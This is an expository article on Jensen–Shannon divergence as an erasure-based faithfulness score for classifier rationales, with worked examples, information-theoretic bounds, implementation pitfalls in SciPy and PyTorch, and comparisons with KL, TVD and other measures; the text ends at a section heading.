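# Jensen–Shannon divergence as a faithfulness score for rationales

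## What a rationale is and what makes it faithful

A rationale is a set of words from a text, offered as the explanation of a classifier's decision about that text. It is faithful if the classifier used those words to reach its decision. Researchers in natural language processing mostly test this by deleting the highlighted words, running the classifier again and measuring how much its output changes. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, is one way to measure that change.

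A text classifier takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. AG News, a collection of news articles common in this literature, has four classes: World, Sports, Business and Science. The four probabilities add up to one and together form the output distribution. Most users look only at the predicted class, which is the one with the highest probability.

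In an invented example, the text is a headline with its byline, "Rangers sign striker as club shares jump, by Dan Moore". The classifier's full prediction, p, is 0.03 for World, 0.80 for Sports, 0.15 for Business and 0.02 for Science. Somebody wants to know why the predicted class is Sports.

### Two ways of getting a rationale

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the supporting evidence, defines rationales as "snippets that support outputs". Other researchers call them highlights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes rationales, which contain only tokens from the input, from explanations that a model writes in its own words.

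The more common way to get a rationale starts with a feature scoring method, which gives each token a number for its importance. Sun sorts these methods into families. Some delete, mask or replace tokens one at a time and record the change in the output. Others take the gradient of the output with respect to the token's internal representation. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, and Shapley methods average a token's contribution over many combinations of tokens. Another group uses attention weights, the numbers a network uses to weight its inputs when it combines them, as importance scores.

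Scores are continuous and a rationale is a set of tokens, so turning scores into a rationale requires a cutoff. DeYoung and colleagues keep as many tokens as people marked on average in the same dataset. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, start from a fixed share of the text, 20% on three of their datasets and 10% on the fourth. They take either the top-scoring tokens, wherever they appear, or the top-scoring unbroken span. With a cutoff of two tokens, one scoring method might select "Rangers" and "striker" from the headline and another might select "Dan" and "Moore", even though the classifier and its prediction are the same.

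The other way is to build the selection into the model. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, train two networks together: a generator that selects words, and an encoder that predicts from the selected words alone. Their example is a beer review with five stars for the beer's look, where the rationale should be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nobody shows the generator the right words. It learns from a cost that training tries to make small:

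cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the text, y the correct rating, and z a string of ones and zeros that marks each word as selected or not. The first term is the encoder's error on the selected words alone. The second penalizes each selected word. The third penalizes each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. The two λs set the weights of these penalties.

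Such models can be hard to train. The generator's choices are all-or-nothing, so training has to sample them, and *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) warns of high variance because there are so many possible rationales. DeYoung and colleagues had this kind of trouble on two of their datasets. Without human-marked rationales to learn from, training degenerated, and the model's rationales had zero overlap with the human ones.

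A selector comes with its own predictor, which never receives the discarded words, so DeYoung and colleagues count such models as faithful by construction and do not run their faithfulness measures on them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue instead that built-in interpretability is a claim that still needs to be verified. A feature scoring method, by contrast, explains an existing classifier that was given the whole text. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the top-scoring tokens mattered to the prediction, so these methods are the ones that most need a deletion test.

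### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Earlier work often conflated the two.

Suppose Dan Moore wrote only sports articles in the training data, and the classifier learned to rely on his name. A rationale that highlights "Rangers" and "striker" would convince a reader but give them a false belief about the classifier. Highlighting "Dan Moore" looks like a mistake, but it correctly shows what the classifier relied on. A developer needs to know this because the classifier could mislabel Moore's articles if he starts writing about business.

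Asking people which rationale is better will not show which is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that users work better with the explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the better-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though every highlight was random.

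By the same reasoning, the figure Lei and colleagues report for beer reviews measures plausibility, and their model does well on it. About 96% of the words the model selected for appearance were in sentences that people had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention baseline.

The test should not use the true label, for a related reason. A rationale should explain the prediction the model made, even if it was wrong. Wrong predictions also have causes, and they are often the ones people most want explained. An evaluation that depends on correct labels brings in people's views of what the model should have done. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore use the classifier's own prediction on the full text as the reference when they measure how much masking a rationale changes its classifications.

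In one example from Chrysostomou and Aletras, a model had to infer from the abstract of a clinical trial how two treatments compared after 12 months. The abstract reported a significant difference at 3 and 6 months and none at 12, but the model wrongly answered that there was a significant increase. One candidate rationale contained the passage with the right answer. Chrysostomou and Aletras judged that a shorter one pointed to something directly related to the mistake. Anyone grading by the true label would favour the first rationale, though it does little to explain why the model went wrong. Their preference for the second rests on their own reading, since both rationales got full marks on the two faithfulness measures they used.

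### The reasoning behind erasure

Taking tokens away should change the model's output if the model relied on them, and leave the output roughly the same if it ignored them. Removing or neutralising tokens to see how the output changes is called erasure.

Suppose the tester deletes "Dan Moore" from the headline and runs the classifier again, and it now returns 0.05 for World, 0.30 for Sports, 0.62 for Business and 0.03 for Science. This is the reduced prediction, q. Deleting "Rangers" and "striker" instead leaves Sports at 0.76. This suggests that the prediction depended mainly on the byline. The test takes one extra run for each candidate rationale and requires no human opinion or access to the inside of the model.

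The argument is that if a model relied on certain tokens, removing them should change its output. People who use the score infer the converse, that a change in output shows reliance, and they also treat a larger change as greater faithfulness. Chrysostomou and Aletras state this explicitly as their main assumption. They assume that a sufficiently faithful rationale is the one whose removal changes the output most.

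Testing a rationale by removing tokens relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more to the model than others and that each part contributes independently. The test depends mostly on independence, because a tester can attribute the whole change to the removed tokens only if the remaining tokens contribute exactly what they did before. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption as common in the literature and are careful not to endorse it.

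### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues defined two scores based on erasure. Here, m(x)ⱼ is the probability that model m gives to class j, the class it predicted for the full text x. The rationale is r, and x∖r is the text without it.

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness measures how much the predicted class's probability falls when the rationale is removed from the input. For "Dan Moore" it is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and for "Rangers, striker" it is 0.04. Higher values are better. A negative value means that the model became more confident in its answer without the tokens that supposedly explain it.

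To measure sufficiency, the tester does the opposite, keeping the rationale and deleting everything else. If "Dan Moore" alone gives Sports a probability of 0.74, sufficiency is 0.06. Despite the name, a lower score is better, because a small gap means that the rationale nearly reproduces the original probability by itself. Chrysostomou and Aletras reverse and rescale the measure to make higher scores better, so two papers can report "sufficiency" on scales that run in opposite directions.

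For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues also avoid betting on a single cut. They compute both measures with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens as the rationale and average the results. Their results on film reviews, from a classifier built on the language model BERT, show plausibility and faithfulness coming apart:

| Scoring method | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness |
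|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Agreement here is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the tokens people marked get higher scores. On the film reviews, attention agreed best with people. LIME barely beat random scores on agreement, but removing the tokens it scored highest hurt the prediction most. Ranking the methods by agreement alone would therefore have put them in the wrong order for faithfulness, at least as measured by comprehensiveness. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME came first on both measures.

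Those classifiers are old now, but the two measures are still in use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing attention layers from large language models affects explanations, uses both.

When DeYoung and colleagues presented their measures, they wrote that "how best to measure rationale faithfulness is an open question", and it remains open. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the consistency between faithfulness measures questionable. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders.

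Shanklin and colleagues argue that a rationale can be interpreted in two ways. It can mean that the prediction depends on these tokens, or that these tokens are enough to support it. Suppose Moore's byline appeared both above and below the article. If either copy alone could support the prediction, a rationale made of one copy would have excellent sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness would be close to zero because the other copy would remain after it was deleted. Both scores would be correct. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure must depend on what the explanation is for. A JSD score compares the full prediction with the prediction after the rationale is removed, so, like comprehensiveness, it addresses dependence rather than sufficiency.

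### How divergences came in

Comprehensiveness measures the change in a single class's probability, while a divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after the rationale is removed. Removing "Dan Moore" lowered the probability of Sports by 0.50 and raised that of Business by 0.47, but comprehensiveness would have been the same if the 0.50 had been spread evenly over the other three classes.

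The underlying comparison is older than the work on rationales. Chrysostomou and Aletras trace the intuition that removing important parts of an input shifts the output probabilities more than removing unimportant ones to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, among others. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to test whether attention weights show what mattered to a text classifier. They set chosen weights to zero, left the text unchanged, and measured the divergence between the output distributions before and after. They also recorded whether the predicted class changed, and granted that many quantities could arguably have served as the measure. Chrysostomou and Aletras later applied JSD to rationales, masking tokens in the text and using the size of the shift to choose among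 candidate rationales. They also tried Kullback–Leibler divergence (the asymmetric measure from which JSD is built), perplexity and the difference in the predicted class's probability. All four performed comparably, and they presented their main results with JSD for clarity.

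## Computing the Jensen–Shannon score for one prediction

The JSD score for a rationale depends only on two lists of numbers, the full prediction p and the reduced prediction q. How the tester removes the tokens affects q, but the arithmetic is the same for every removal method.

A second invented article is about a minister's trip to Geneva for talks on oil exports. The classifier uses the same four classes as before, in the order World, Sports, Business and Science, and its full prediction is p = (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02). The rationale consists of the words "minister" and "Geneva". Without them, the text looks more like a story about the oil trade, and the reduced prediction is q = (0.40, 0.10, 0.45, 0.05).

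### From KL divergence to JSD

JSD is built from Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions class by class:

KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ / qⱼ)

For each class j, the formula multiplies the first probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Where the distributions agree, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. By convention, a class with pⱼ = 0 contributes nothing. The result is in bits for base-2 logarithms and in nats for natural logarithms.

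KL divergence is awkward as a score because it depends on the order of the distributions. In the example, KL(p‖q) is 0.859 bits and KL(q‖p) is 1.456 bits. KL divergence is also infinite whenever the second distribution gives zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability under the first. *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* (Lin, 1991) introduced a family of measures that remain finite in such cases. JSD is the member of that family that gives p and q equal weight.

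Instead of comparing p with q directly, JSD compares each of them with their average:

m = (p + q) / 2

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The score is symmetric, so swapping p and q doesn't change it. It is always finite because mⱼ is at least half of pⱼ and at least half of qⱼ, so neither pⱼ/mⱼ nor qⱼ/mⱼ can exceed 2. One reason to use the average as the reference point is that no other distribution has a smaller total KL divergence from p and q, as Sason (2014) notes in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a Refined Bound*.

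### The example in full

For the Geneva article, m = (0.65, 0.075, 0.24, 0.035). The table gives each class's terms in bits. Rounding causes small discrepancies in the last digit.

| Class | p | q | m | p log₂(p/m) | q log₂(q/m) | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.650 | 0.4225 | −0.2802 | 0.0712 |
| Sports | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | −0.0292 | 0.0415 | 0.0061 |
| Business | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.240 | −0.0900 | 0.4081 | 0.1591 |
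| Science | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.035 | −0.0161 | 0.0257 | 0.0048 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2871 | 0.1952 | 0.2411 |

KL(p‖m) is 0.287 bits and KL(q‖m) is 0.195 bits, so the JSD score is 0.241 bits. The same score is 0.167 nats, and the square root of the value in bits is 0.491.

Although individual KL terms can be negative, Endres and Schindelin (2003) show in *A new metric for probability distributions* that each class's combined contribution, given in the last column, is at least zero, and is zero only if the class has the same probability in both distributions. We can therefore read each class's share of the score from that column. Business accounts for about two thirds of the score, even though it gained only 0.42 of probability and World lost 0.50. This is because JSD depends on proportions as well as amounts, and the probability of Business rose fifteenfold, while that of World fell by a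 little over half.

Removing the byline "Dan Moore" from the earlier headline also lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.50 and moved most of that to Business, but the score is lower, at 0.199 bits. Business already had a probability of 0.15 before the removal, so its rise was proportionally smaller.

There is an equivalent formula in terms of entropy, the usual measure of how uncertain a distribution is:

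H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

In the example, H(p) is 0.618 bits and H(q) is 1.595 bits, so their average is 1.107 bits. H(m) is 1.348 bits, so the difference is again 0.241 bits.

Endres and Schindelin explain this form through data compression. Suppose someone records a long series of labels, each drawn from p or q with equal probability, without knowing which distribution produced each label. The best code is one designed for m, which uses H(m) bits per label on average. An observer who knew the source of each label could switch between two codes and use only the average of H(p) and H(q). JSD is the number of extra bits per label that the first person uses because they don't know the source.

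### The range from 0 to 1 bit

A score of 0 means that p and q are identical, so removing the rationale changed none of the class probabilities. This follows because KL divergence is zero only between equal distributions, and both terms of the formula are therefore zero only if p = m and q = m.

The Jensen–Shannon score is at most 1 bit. Since pⱼ/mⱼ cannot exceed 2, its base-2 logarithm cannot exceed 1. KL(p‖m) is a weighted average of these logarithms, so it cannot exceed 1 bit, and the same is true of KL(q‖m). The score reaches 1 bit only if no class has positive probability under both p and q. The classifier would have to choose from one set of classes with the rationale present and from a completely separate set without it.

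Ordinary classifiers never quite reach 1 bit. They usually produce probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the network's raw scores and divides each by their total, so every class keeps at least a little probability. The full prediction also limits how high the score can go. For the Geneva article's p, the largest possible score is 0.929 bits, which would require the reduced prediction to put all its probability on Science, the least likely class in the full prediction. If p had been 0.25 for every class, no reduced prediction could score above 0.549 bits. A rationale for a very uncertain prediction therefore can't score near 1 bit, however much the classifier relied on it.

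At the other end of the scale, scores shrink faster than the changes they measure. Endres and Schindelin derive an approximation for distributions that are close together, which in terms of JSD is:

JSD ≈ ⅛ Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² / qⱼ (in nats)

Because the difference is squared, halving a small change cuts the score to about a quarter. With two classes, the score is 0.0097 bits when the predicted class's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.70, and 0.0026 bits when it falls to 0.75. A fall from 0.80 to 0.30 is ten times as large as the fall to 0.75, but its score of 0.191 bits is about 74 times as large. A score near zero may therefore reflect a shift of several percentage points.

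### What one label reveals

Suppose a tester tosses a fair coin to decide whether to leave the rationale in the text or take it out, then runs the classifier and draws one label at random according to the output probabilities. JSD is the average amount of information, in bits, that the label gives about whether the rationale was present.

The *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* page in the documentation for dit, a Python package for information theory, explains the same idea with two urns of coloured balls. In one example, one urn is split evenly between red and blue and the other between blue and green, which gives a JSD of 0.5 bits. Half the time the ball is red or green, which identifies the urn and so gives 1 bit. The other half of the time it is blue, which is equally likely to have come from either urn and so gives 0 bits.

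A classifier's labels are rarely so clear-cut. Endres and Schindelin work out the general case with Bayes' rule. Before seeing the label, the observer gives each side of the coin a probability of ½. After seeing label j, the observer gives a probability of pⱼ / (pⱼ + qⱼ) that the rationale was present. The information gained is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones, and the expected gain over all labels equals the JSD.

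| Label drawn | How often | Probability that the rationale was present | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 65% | 0.692 | 0.110 bits |
| Sports | 7.5% | 0.333 | 0.082 bits |
| Business | 24% | 0.063 | 0.663 bits |
| Science | 3.5% | 0.286 | 0.137 bits |

In the example, the label Business occurs about a quarter of the time, and when it does, the rationale was almost certainly missing. World occurs much more often but leaves considerable doubt about whether the rationale was present, because the classifier still gives it a probability of 0.40 without the rationale. Weighting each label's information gain by how often the label occurs gives 0.241 bits.

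The label has to be drawn at random. The classifier's top class is World with the rationale and Business without it, so somebody who saw the top class instead would always know the answer. The score is far below 1 bit because it measures the overlap between the distributions, and p and q overlap a lot even though their top classes differ.

### Lin's bounds on guessing

The same game can end with the observer guessing from the label whether the rationale was present. The error is the probability of guessing wrong under the best strategy, which is to pick whichever prediction gives the label a higher probability. For the Geneva article, the best strategy is to guess "present" after World and "removed" after any other label.

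The observer is wrong if the coin flip removed the rationale and the label is still World, which has probability ½ × 0.40 = 0.20, or if the rationale was present and the label is not World, which has probability ½ × (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.05. The total probability of error is therefore 0.25, compared with 0.50 for someone who ignored the label.

Lin showed that JSD puts limits on this error from both sides. With JSD in bits:

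¼ (1 − JSD)² ≤ error ≤ ½ (1 − JSD)

A JSD of 0.241 means the error is between 0.144 and 0.379, a range that includes the true value of 0.25. The limits are quite far apart, so they are more useful for interpreting a score than for finding the error, which anyone who has p and q can calculate exactly, as above.

*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) proves the upper limit. In any choice between two possibilities, the error is at most half the equivocation, which is the uncertainty that remains after the observation. A fair coin starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and the label removes JSD bits on average, so 1 − JSD bits remain and the error is at most half of that. To prove this, they show that the inequality holds for each label. The chance of a wrong guess after a label is the smaller of the two probabilities the observer is left with, which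 is at most half the entropy of that pair. After World, for example, the chance of error is 0.308 and half the entropy is 0.445. Averaging over all the labels gives the bound.

Lin's lower limit is looser than it needs to be. If p and q are identical, the label is useless and the error must be 0.50, but the formula only guarantees 0.25. A result from Sason gives a better one. Sason finds the smallest JSD that two distributions can have for a given total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. The error under the best strategy is (1 − TVD)/2, so the result is also a statement about guessing:

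h(error) ≥ 1 − JSD

where h(e) is the entropy, in bits, of a two-way choice with probabilities e and 1 − e. For the Geneva article, this raises the lower limit from 0.144 to about 0.219. For identical distributions, it gives exactly 0.50. No better limit can be had from JSD alone, because some pairs of two-class distributions meet it exactly.

### The square root as a distance

Like a distance, JSD is never negative, is zero only for identical distributions, and is the same in both directions. But it fails the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route cannot be longer than a detour. For the two-class distributions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the direct JSD is 1 bit, while a detour through (0.5, 0.5) has two steps of 0.311 bits each, for a total of 0.623.

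Endres and Schindelin proved that the square root of the JSD does satisfy the triangle inequality, which makes it a metric. In the same example, the direct distance is still 1, but each half of the detour is now 0.558, for a total of 1.116. Their metric is the square root of twice the JSD, but the constant factor doesn't affect the proof.

For rationales, this matters mainly when a tester removes tokens in stages. Suppose the tester removes "minister", records the prediction, and then removes "Geneva" as well. On the square-root scale, the distance between the original prediction and the final one cannot exceed the sum of the two steps. This limit doesn't always hold for plain JSD scores, so adding up the scores of successive removals can understate the total change. Either scale works for finding which of several rationales moved one prediction furthest, because taking a square root doesn't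 change the order.

### Mistakes in practice

Most implementation errors return a plausible score instead of crashing the program. The Geneva article is a convenient test case because each mistake produces a recognisable value.

| What the code calculates | Result |
|---|---|
| JSD in bits | 0.241 |
| JSD in nats | 0.167 |
| Square root of JSD in bits | 0.491 |
| Square root of JSD in nats | 0.409 |
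| Both KL divergences added without halving, in bits | 0.482 |
| Average of KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p), in bits | 1.158 |
| JSD with the arguments of both KL divergences swapped, in nats | 0.234 |
| JSD with a logarithm missing | −1.254 |

The maximum JSD is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats, so a score of 0.6 is close to the maximum in nats but well short of it in bits. A score above 0.693 cannot be in nats, but a lower one could be in either unit, so papers should state which they use.

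The name "Jensen–Shannon divergence" is also used inconsistently. Sason uses it as another name for the sum of the two KL divergences from the average, which is double the usual quantity. Jeffreys' divergence, which Sason defines as the average of KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p), sounds similar but does not use the average m, and it can be infinite. Chrysostomou and Aletras describe JSD correctly in words, but their printed formulas for KL and JSD have misplaced brackets. Checking the code against a known value is safer than copying a formula.

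In SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, `scipy.spatial.distance.jensenshannon` returns the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It uses natural logarithms unless the caller sets the base. With the default settings, it returns 0.409 for the Geneva article. Setting the base to 2 gives 0.491, and squaring that gives the score in bits. The function in dit returns the divergence itself.

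Computing the mean score over many texts from the square roots of their scores requires squaring each root before averaging. For example, two texts with scores of 0.04 and 0.36 bits have a mean score of 0.20. Their roots are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4, and squaring that average gives 0.16 instead.

SciPy's function also works down the columns of an array by default. Researchers usually store predictions with one text per row and one class per column, so they need to set the axis to 1. If they forget, a batch of a thousand texts produces four numbers, one for each class, instead of a thousand.

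Passing logits to SciPy's function in place of probabilities gives a wrong score. Logits are the raw scores that a network produces before softmax turns them into probabilities. The function rescales any input that does not add up to 1, which hides the mistake when all the logits are positive. In the example, the logits (4.89, 2.00, 1.49, 1.09) correspond to p, and (4.08, 2.70, 4.20, 2.00) correspond to q. Given these logits, the function would return a root equivalent to 0.041 bits, about a sixth of the true score. Adding the same constant to every logit would change this wrong answer but leave the probabilities unchanged. Applying softmax first and checking that each prediction adds up to 1 prevents the mistake.

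People who write their own JSD code often use the KL function in PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. The function takes its arguments in the opposite order from the usual notation. To calculate KL(p‖m), the caller passes log m first and then p, which the function treats as ordinary probabilities by default.

Swapping the distributions gives KL(m‖p) and KL(m‖q). For the Geneva article, the result is 0.234 nats, close enough to the correct 0.241 bits that someone who overlooks the units might think the code worked. The swapped version also has no upper limit and can be infinite.

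Forgetting the logarithm is easier to spot because it makes the result negative, and a true KL divergence is never negative. In the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.nn.functional.kl_div result different from TF/Scipy implementation*, a user got the same value from SciPy and TensorFlow but a different one from PyTorch. The reply was that the first argument should have been log-probabilities.

Another error comes from the default reduction, which divides the sum of the terms by the number of elements. A single four-class prediction therefore gets a quarter of its true score. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.kl_div* recommends "batchmean", which divides by the size of the first dimension. This gives the correct average over a batch, but if the caller passes one prediction as a plain list of four numbers, the first dimension is 4 and the score is again a quarter of its true value.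 For a single prediction, "sum" is safe. To score each text in a batch separately, the caller can turn the reduction off and add up the terms in each row.

**Rounding near zero.** When the rationale barely affects the prediction, the entropy formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and the rounding error can be as large as the answer. Suppose an evenly split two-class prediction shifts by 0.0003. The true score is about 0.000000065 bits, near the limit of what single precision can resolve for numbers close to 1. The calculated score may therefore be zero or slightly negative. Taking the square root of a negative score produces an error or a "not a number" result, which can spoil the average for a whole dataset. Double precision makes this much less likely, and setting any remaining tiny negative scores to zero before taking the square root prevents it.

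A very small probability can round down to 0, and computing 0 × log 0 in code will usually return "not a number" instead of the 0 that the convention requires. Code can safely skip those terms, because a class with no probability in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's KL divergence from m. Adding a small constant to every probability also avoids the problem, but it changes the distributions and requires rescaling each one to sum to 1.

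## Choosing between Jensen–Shannon divergence and other measures of change

Several measures besides JSD can compare the full prediction p with the reduced prediction q. They differ in which changes count as large, and they can rank two rationales differently by how much each changed a prediction.

### The measures on one example

For the Geneva article, removing "minister" and "Geneva" turned p = (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) into q = (0.40, 0.10, 0.45, 0.05).

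The simplest measure is comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability. For World it is 0.50, and the positive sign means the rationale supported the prediction.

Total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute changes, is ½ (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.42 + 0.03) = 0.50. Halving avoids counting probability twice when it moves from one class to another, so TVD is the total probability lost by the classes that lost any. For the Geneva article, it equals the fall in World's probability because no other class lost any.

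The two directions of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence emphasise different classes. KL(p‖q) weights each class by its probability in the full prediction, so it mostly reflects the drop in the probability of World. KL(q‖p) uses the probabilities in the reduced prediction as weights and mostly reflects the rise in the probability of Business.

Perplexity is closely related to KL. Chrysostomou and Aletras define it as the exponential of the cross-entropy between the two predictions:

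perplexity = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln qⱼ)

The cross-entropy is the entropy of p plus KL(p‖q), so perplexity also depends on the entropy of p and has no fixed value for "no change". The perplexity for the Geneva article is 2.78, and it would have been 1.53 if the removal had not changed any probability.

Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

Hellinger distance = √(1 − Σⱼ √(pⱼqⱼ))

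The last measure is whether the removal causes a decision flip, meaning that the predicted class changes.

| Measure | Geneva article | Possible values | Same if p and q swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in predicted class | 0.50 | −1 to 1 | No |
| TVD | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.86 bits | 0 to infinity | No |
| KL(q‖p) | 1.46 bits | 0 to infinity | No |
| JSD | 0.241 bits | 0 to 1 bit | Yes |
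| Hellinger distance | 0.43 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Perplexity | 2.78 | 1 to infinity | No |
| Decision flip | Yes, World to Business | Yes or no | Yes |

JSD and TVD are on different scales, so a JSD of 0.241 beside a TVD of 0.50 does not mean that JSD detected half as much change. It is more useful to compare which changes each measure ignores or exaggerates.

### Testing the reasons for JSD

Briët and Harremoës (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, list the usual attractions of JSD, including its symmetry and upper limit. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, use similar points to argue explicitly for JSD over KL. IHDec is a method for making language models follow higher-priority instructions when instructions conflict. It deletes the text of one party, such as the user, from the input and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change.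 This is the same comparison as the one between p and q.

**Symmetry.** Liu and colleagues argue that a deletion has no direction, so using KL would mean choosing one distribution arbitrarily as the reference. This is less convincing for rationales, because the full prediction p is the one that needs explaining, while the reduced prediction q comes from a damaged text. That makes p a natural reference and KL(p‖q) a defensible choice.

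Still, anyone who uses KL has to choose a direction, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the full prediction p is (0.80, 0.19, 0.01), and the prediction q is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) after removing one rationale and (0.65, 0.15, 0.20) after removing another. KL(p‖q) ranks the first rationale higher, at 0.57 bits against 0.26, while KL(q‖p) ranks the second higher, at 0.62 against 0.24. KL(p‖q) is large when a class with some probability drops to nearly zero, and KL(q‖p) is large when a class with almost no probability gains some. JSD is sensitive to both changes and doesn't require choosing a direction, though here it scores the two rationales almost equally, at 0.078 and 0.083 bits.

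**Finiteness.** Liu and colleagues say that the zero probabilities that make KL infinite are common when they delete part of a prompt. Softmax classifiers produce zeros only through rounding, so the usual problem with them is a very large KL rather than an infinite one. If the predicted class falls from 0.95 to 0.01 in a two-class task, KL(p‖q) is 6.0 bits. If it falls to 0.0001, KL is 12.3 bits. For most purposes these two drops are equivalent, and their JSD scores are close, at 0.82 and 0.85. A few overconfident predictions could dominate the average KL over a dataset, but no single text can add more than 1 bit to a sum of JSD scores.

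**Boundedness.** Liu and colleagues also say that an upper limit makes scores comparable across models and parts of a prompt. The limit makes them less comparable than this suggests, because the highest reachable score depends on the full prediction. Two texts scored from 0 to 1 can therefore have different chances of reaching a given score.

The best reason to prefer a divergence to the fall in the predicted class's probability is that a divergence is sensitive to every class. Suppose a classifier labels reports of clinical trials by whether the treatment made no difference, increased an outcome or decreased it. With the full text, it gives these classes probabilities of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). After the tester removes a phrase, it gives (0.50, 0.05, 0.45). The predicted class's probability has not fallen, but the divergence is positive because the other two probabilities have changed.

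The predicted class's probability does not fall and the decision does not flip, so by either measure the phrase had no effect. But the phrase determined which of the other classes received substantial probability. TVD is 0.40 and JSD is 0.266 bits, slightly more than for the Geneva article, where the predicted class lost half the probability it could lose.

Whether that movement should count depends on the question. If the question is why the classifier answered "no difference", one can reasonably say that the phrase was not the reason. But the fall in that answer's probability is a badly misleading measure of what the phrase did to the classifier's output as a whole. This problem cannot arise in a two-class task, because any probability one class loses goes to the other.

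Liu and colleagues also justify using JSD by writing that it "lower-bounds the Bayes error", citing Lin. The Bayes error is the lowest possible error in the guessing game described earlier. Taken literally, their claim is false, because when p and q have no class in common, JSD is 1 bit and the error is 0. Lin's actual lower bound on the error shrinks as JSD grows.

They are right that a small JSD proves the two distributions are nearly indistinguishable, but showing this takes Sason's tighter lower bound, because Lin's is too weak. "Small" should still be read cautiously. Under Sason's bound, a JSD of 0.01 bits allows a TVD of almost 0.12, which means almost twelve percentage points of probability can move from some outcomes to others.

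Liu and colleagues call JSD a proxy for influence, not a way of identifying causes, because a large score can also come from a change in the prompt's length or in the position of the remaining text. A low score for a rationale should also be interpreted carefully, since the text may repeat the same evidence elsewhere.

TVD and Hellinger distance are also symmetric, finite, bounded and sensitive to every class. The four main reasons for using JSD are therefore reasons to prefer it to KL or to the fall in the predicted class's probability, but not to TVD or Hellinger distance. Of these three, only JSD has an interpretation in bits, but TVD's interpretation is at least as simple because it determines the Bayes error exactly.

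### A score without a sign

JSD cannot show whether a rationale supported the prediction. In a two-class task, it is 0.169 bits whether removing the rationale lowers the predicted class's probability from 1.00 to 0.70 or raises it from 0.70 to 1.00. In the second case, the removed tokens were evidence against the class they were supposed to explain.

This can lead a tester to the wrong rationale for a single text. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.70 that the review "A dull plot, but superb acting" is positive. Removing "superb" lowers this to 0.50, and removing "dull" raises it to 0.95. The JSD scores are 0.030 bits for "superb" and 0.085 bits for "dull". A tester who picks the word with the higher score will therefore choose "dull" to explain why the classifier rated the review positive.

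The score is correct as a measure of influence, since "dull" influenced the classifier more than "superb" did, but it doesn't show whether a word supports the prediction. The signed fall is 0.20 for "superb", which supports the prediction, and −0.25 for "dull", which counts against it.

TVD and Hellinger distance also don't show whether removing tokens raised or lowered the probability of the class. Neither does KL, despite its asymmetry. KL(p‖q) is 0.51 bits when that probability falls from 1.00 to 0.70 and infinite when it rises from 0.70 to 1.00, so tokens that counted against the class score far higher than tokens that supported it.

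### Equal falls with unequal scores

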